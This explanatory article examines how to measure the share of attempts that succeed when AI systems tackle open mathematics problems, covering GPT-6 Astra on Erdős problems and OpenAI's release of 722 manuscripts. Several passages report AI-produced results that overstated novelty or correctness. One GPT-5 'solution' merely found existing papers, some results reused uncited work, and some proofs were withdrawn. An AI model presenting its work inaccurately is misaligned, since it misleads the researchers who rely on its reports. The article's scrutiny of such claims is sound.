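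Problems that were settled more than once also yielded fewer distinct arguments than proofs. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. A new argument for a settled result can be useful to mathematicians, but it doesn't add to the number of problems settled.

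Even so, a single attempt at each problem would have missed some hits. A system with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Some of the 56 unsolved problems may be of this kind, but most were probably much harder for GPT-6 Astra. If all 56 were equally difficult, 172 failures in a row would suggest a chance of success below about 1.7% per attempt.

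Problem 1 shows how valuable a rare hit can be. Erdős posed it in 1931 and called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The n powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) form such a set, and the largest is half of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets of n numbers in which the largest was about 22% of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if the set is large enough.

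A newer system soon solved problems that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved, by AI or otherwise, as of 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. A long run of failures is therefore evidence about the system that failed, and a better system may solve the same problems without making more attempts.

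### Four thousand problems, 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written mostly by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. OpenAI calls the papers on one problem a "result family", which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Counting manuscripts instead of families would therefore almost double the number of hits.

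International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. About 9% of the problems led to a published family. This rate is per problem, not per attempt, since some problems took more than one attempt. It also depends on OpenAI's judgment of significance, since the model may have solved other problems that the company considered too minor to publish.

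A stricter threshold gives a much lower ratio. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that Proof of Atlas, a ranking of open problems, credits the release with 90 of the 500 most important, which would be about 2% of the problems attempted. Several of the claims are extraordinary. One is a reduction in the best known exponent for multiplying large matrices, which measures how fast the work grows with their size, from about 2.37 to 2.25. Another is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about the limits of computation.

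OpenAI used one fixed procedure for most of the results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The few exceptions include a result on the Riemann zeta function that people edited for readability. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that, according to a spokesperson, nearly all the results came from one agent with one instruction, though some needed several tries. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot.

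Three hours is the time for a success, however, and the time per hit should also include the failures. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total comes to about 32 hours per published family. The true figure may be higher, because failures often use more computing than successes. In the Erdős test, successful attempts stopped once they had a proof, while the rest ran until the money was gone. Thirty-two hours of computing is still very little for a result that specialists have sought for decades, provided the result is correct.

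It is less clear how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of some of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). These problems were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the model proposed problems, it may have favoured ones it could solve, and a list of famous problems chosen by mathematicians would have given a lower hit ratio.

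### What computers and mathematicians have checked

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 results were formally proved, or 4% of the 4,000 problems. The other 216 or so depend on arguments that no computer has fully checked. They may still be correct, but the 9% hit ratio is OpenAI's claim, whereas anyone with the right software can check much of the evidence for the 4%.

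OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

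Three withdrawals in 722 papers is an error rate of at least 0.4%, and the true rate may be higher because people had barely begun to read the papers. The withdrawals also show that the papers are not independent attempts. When several papers use the same construction, a single mistake in it can remove a cluster of apparent hits.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or correctable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about results without a Lean proof. Thezvi is more confident. He argues that many mathematicians would love to catch the model in a mistake, so they would have found far more errors by now if its checking were poor. This argument is reasonable for the famous results, which attract many readers, but weaker for obscure ones, which only a few specialists can follow.

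A Lean proof can also leave doubt about what the system has proved. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well hold, but the Lean check does not verify the paper's argument if the two proofs differ.

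A computer can check answers for errors, but even when the code and the paper agree, a person has to confirm that the formal statement captures the original question before counting a correct answer as a hit. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and their variants. The agent resolved nine (2.5%). Those nine belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously solved only four. In one of the other three, the answer depended on which of several meanings of "density" Erdős had intended.

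Asking another AI model to check a proof is cheaper but less reliable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release. The model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Either the proof or the model could be wrong, and only an expert or a formal proof could settle which. A screen that often rejected correct proofs would discard the rare results that justify making thousands of attempts.

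### Successes without a denominator

The October release is unusual because OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model had tried. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce AI successes but not failures. They also often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance. Adamczewski and Bloom compare such announcements to a numerator without a denominator.

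OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents the ten results that the company announced in August 2026 as a selection, each of which solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not say how many or what the failures had cost. The hit ratio would be 50% if OpenAI had tried 20 problems in total, and 1% if it had tried 1,000.

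Some of these hits were also less original than they seemed. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. This was a milder version of a mistake from October 2025, when an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing papers with solutions. Bloom's website had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers. None of the ten solutions was new, so none should count as a hit.

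A year later AI systems were clearly solving problems that no one had solved before, but their hit ratios were still hard to estimate from the announcements. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI claimed three more major results. It published the model's work on two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of mathematical physics, while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Outsiders can't read that proof, so they can't yet count it as a hit.

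The three-hour average from October is also a poor guide to what the hardest problems require. For Navier–Stokes, one of the most famous results, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time for some 88 hours, or as much as 880,000 hours of agent time. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas and some $15 million of computing. OpenAI denied the allegations.

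Knowing which problems a system can solve is also valuable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved one of the ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces after the August announcement. Thezvi thinks the main obstacle is often just asking the right question. But anyone who repeats a successful attempt starts with a problem already known to be solvable, so their hit ratio will look high because it leaves out other people's failed attempts.

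### The effect on readers

Expert review becomes a serious constraint when AI systems produce hundreds of results. The First Proof challenge tests AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems and asked 30 experts to review the 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. At the same workload per person, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees. Lean proofs reduce the work of finding errors, but referees would still have to judge whether the results are new and important.

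The burden falls unevenly because only a few people know each subject well. In an analysis that Toyo Keizai cites, the manuscripts referred most often to the work of Osamu Fujino, an algebraic geometer at Kyoto University, with 120 citations across 37 papers. He would be an obvious person to ask about many of these papers, and answering could take months away from his own research.

Poor writing adds to the work of reading these papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age describes how a senior colleague of its author tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was less critical,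 and thought that the papers he had seen cited other people's work better than before.

The colleague's remark is relevant to the hit ratio because it describes what an overworked editor does. An expert may struggle through one unreadable paper on an important problem, but an expert who faces hundreds has to reject most of them quickly, including some that are correct. A system can then produce more correct results without people using any more of them. Formal proofs prevent some of this loss, because they let a reader trust a result before understanding it.

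Understanding the solutions takes longer. Bloom found GPT-6 Astra's disproof of problem 1 easier to follow after he reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He calls his explanations of the solutions placeholders until experts can write full papers. A theorem that nobody understands can still be useful, for example as a step in another proof, but mathematicians also want methods they can apply elsewhere. By that standard, many of the October results are not yet hits, even if they are correct.

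Mathematicians have objected to how the companies publish. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement saying that AI companies harm the field by using mathematical problems as benchmarks. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. In his blog post *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University describes a list so disorganised that it was hard to find anything in it. He also asks why OpenAI needed 4,000 problems when fewer would have shown how to improve the model and make its papers readable.

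Woit argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving open problems, although they value new understanding more, and that OpenAI collected as much of that credit as it could. He is a hostile critic, and a company testing a new model has other reasons to try many problems, such as getting a better estimate of the hit ratio. But his objection applies to any field that rewards the number of results. If results become easy to produce but stay hard to explain, researchers who count results will get more of them but not necessarily more knowledge.

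OpenAI says it will improve explanations and citations in future releases and pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the results. This would shift some of the burden of checking back to OpenAI. Sutherland suggests that OpenAI also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would cost less. Other researchers could then avoid wasting attempts on them, or at least see which kinds of problems are hard for the model.

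### Whether the hit ratio stays constant

None of these systems has shown a stable hit ratio as its output grew. The published ratios come from different models and different sets of problems. They range from zero to 70%, and the 70% figure combines the results of four systems. The table includes the first round of First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems in that round. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the model's answers were likely to be correct, but that experts had rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about.

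| Test | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, first round: OpenAI's internal model | 10 | At least 5, probably | 50% |
| First Proof, second round: four systems combined | 10 | 7 with at least one passing grade | 70% |
| Formal Erdős statements: Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős: GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| FrontierMath Erdős: four other models | 68 each | 0 | 0% |
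| October release: OpenAI's unreleased model | About 4,000 | 372 families claimed | 9% |

The choice of problems explains much of the range. Every First Proof problem had a short proof that its contributor already knew, whereas some of Bloom's 68 have gone unsolved for most of a century. A system can therefore have a high hit ratio on one list and a ratio near zero on another, so its ratio is hard to interpret without a description of the list.

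To test whether the ratio is constant, researchers would need to follow one system as it attempts more and more problems of a similar kind. The repeated Erdős attempts come closest to such a test, and their rate of new solutions fell sharply. But a fall was almost inevitable, because the system kept returning to the same 68 problems and each could count only once. The fall doesn't show what would have happened with 68 new problems.

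OpenAI's release covers far more problems but gives only one total. Even a complete record of the 4,000 would not show whether the hit ratio would hold at higher volume. If the model took the problems in random order, the ratio would be about the same in the first thousand as in the last, because each thousand would contain a similar mix of easy and hard problems. The result at higher volume depends on whether the next 4,000 problems would be as important and tractable as these, and that depends on who finds them.

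The supply of good problems is limited, at least in the short term. Bloom chose about a tenth of the unsolved Erdős problems for his list, and by the end of October a quarter of that list had been solved. If people add problems more slowly than AI systems solve them, the remaining ones will be harder on average, and the same system's hit ratio will fall. Solving problems also raises new questions, which could replenish the supply. But Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often harder than answering it, and their benchmark does not test the ability to find questions.

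Better models push the ratio of hits to total output up. Bloom estimated that AI systems had solved three to five Erdős problems of this standard before September 2026, and they solved many more within two months. A company that releases a new model every few months could therefore see a steady or rising ratio even if each model has diminishing returns. A steady ratio would resemble a flat career in Simonton's records, but it would come from replacing the model rather than from a constant chance of success per attempt.

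Anthropic's nine agents did research that experiments could score, and they learned as they worked, so their hit ratio probably didn't stay constant. Chen and colleagues, whose agents also did research of this kind, reported on the best methods the agents found. Those results don't show what share of all attempts succeeded, or whether that share would stay the same if the agents made ten times as many attempts.
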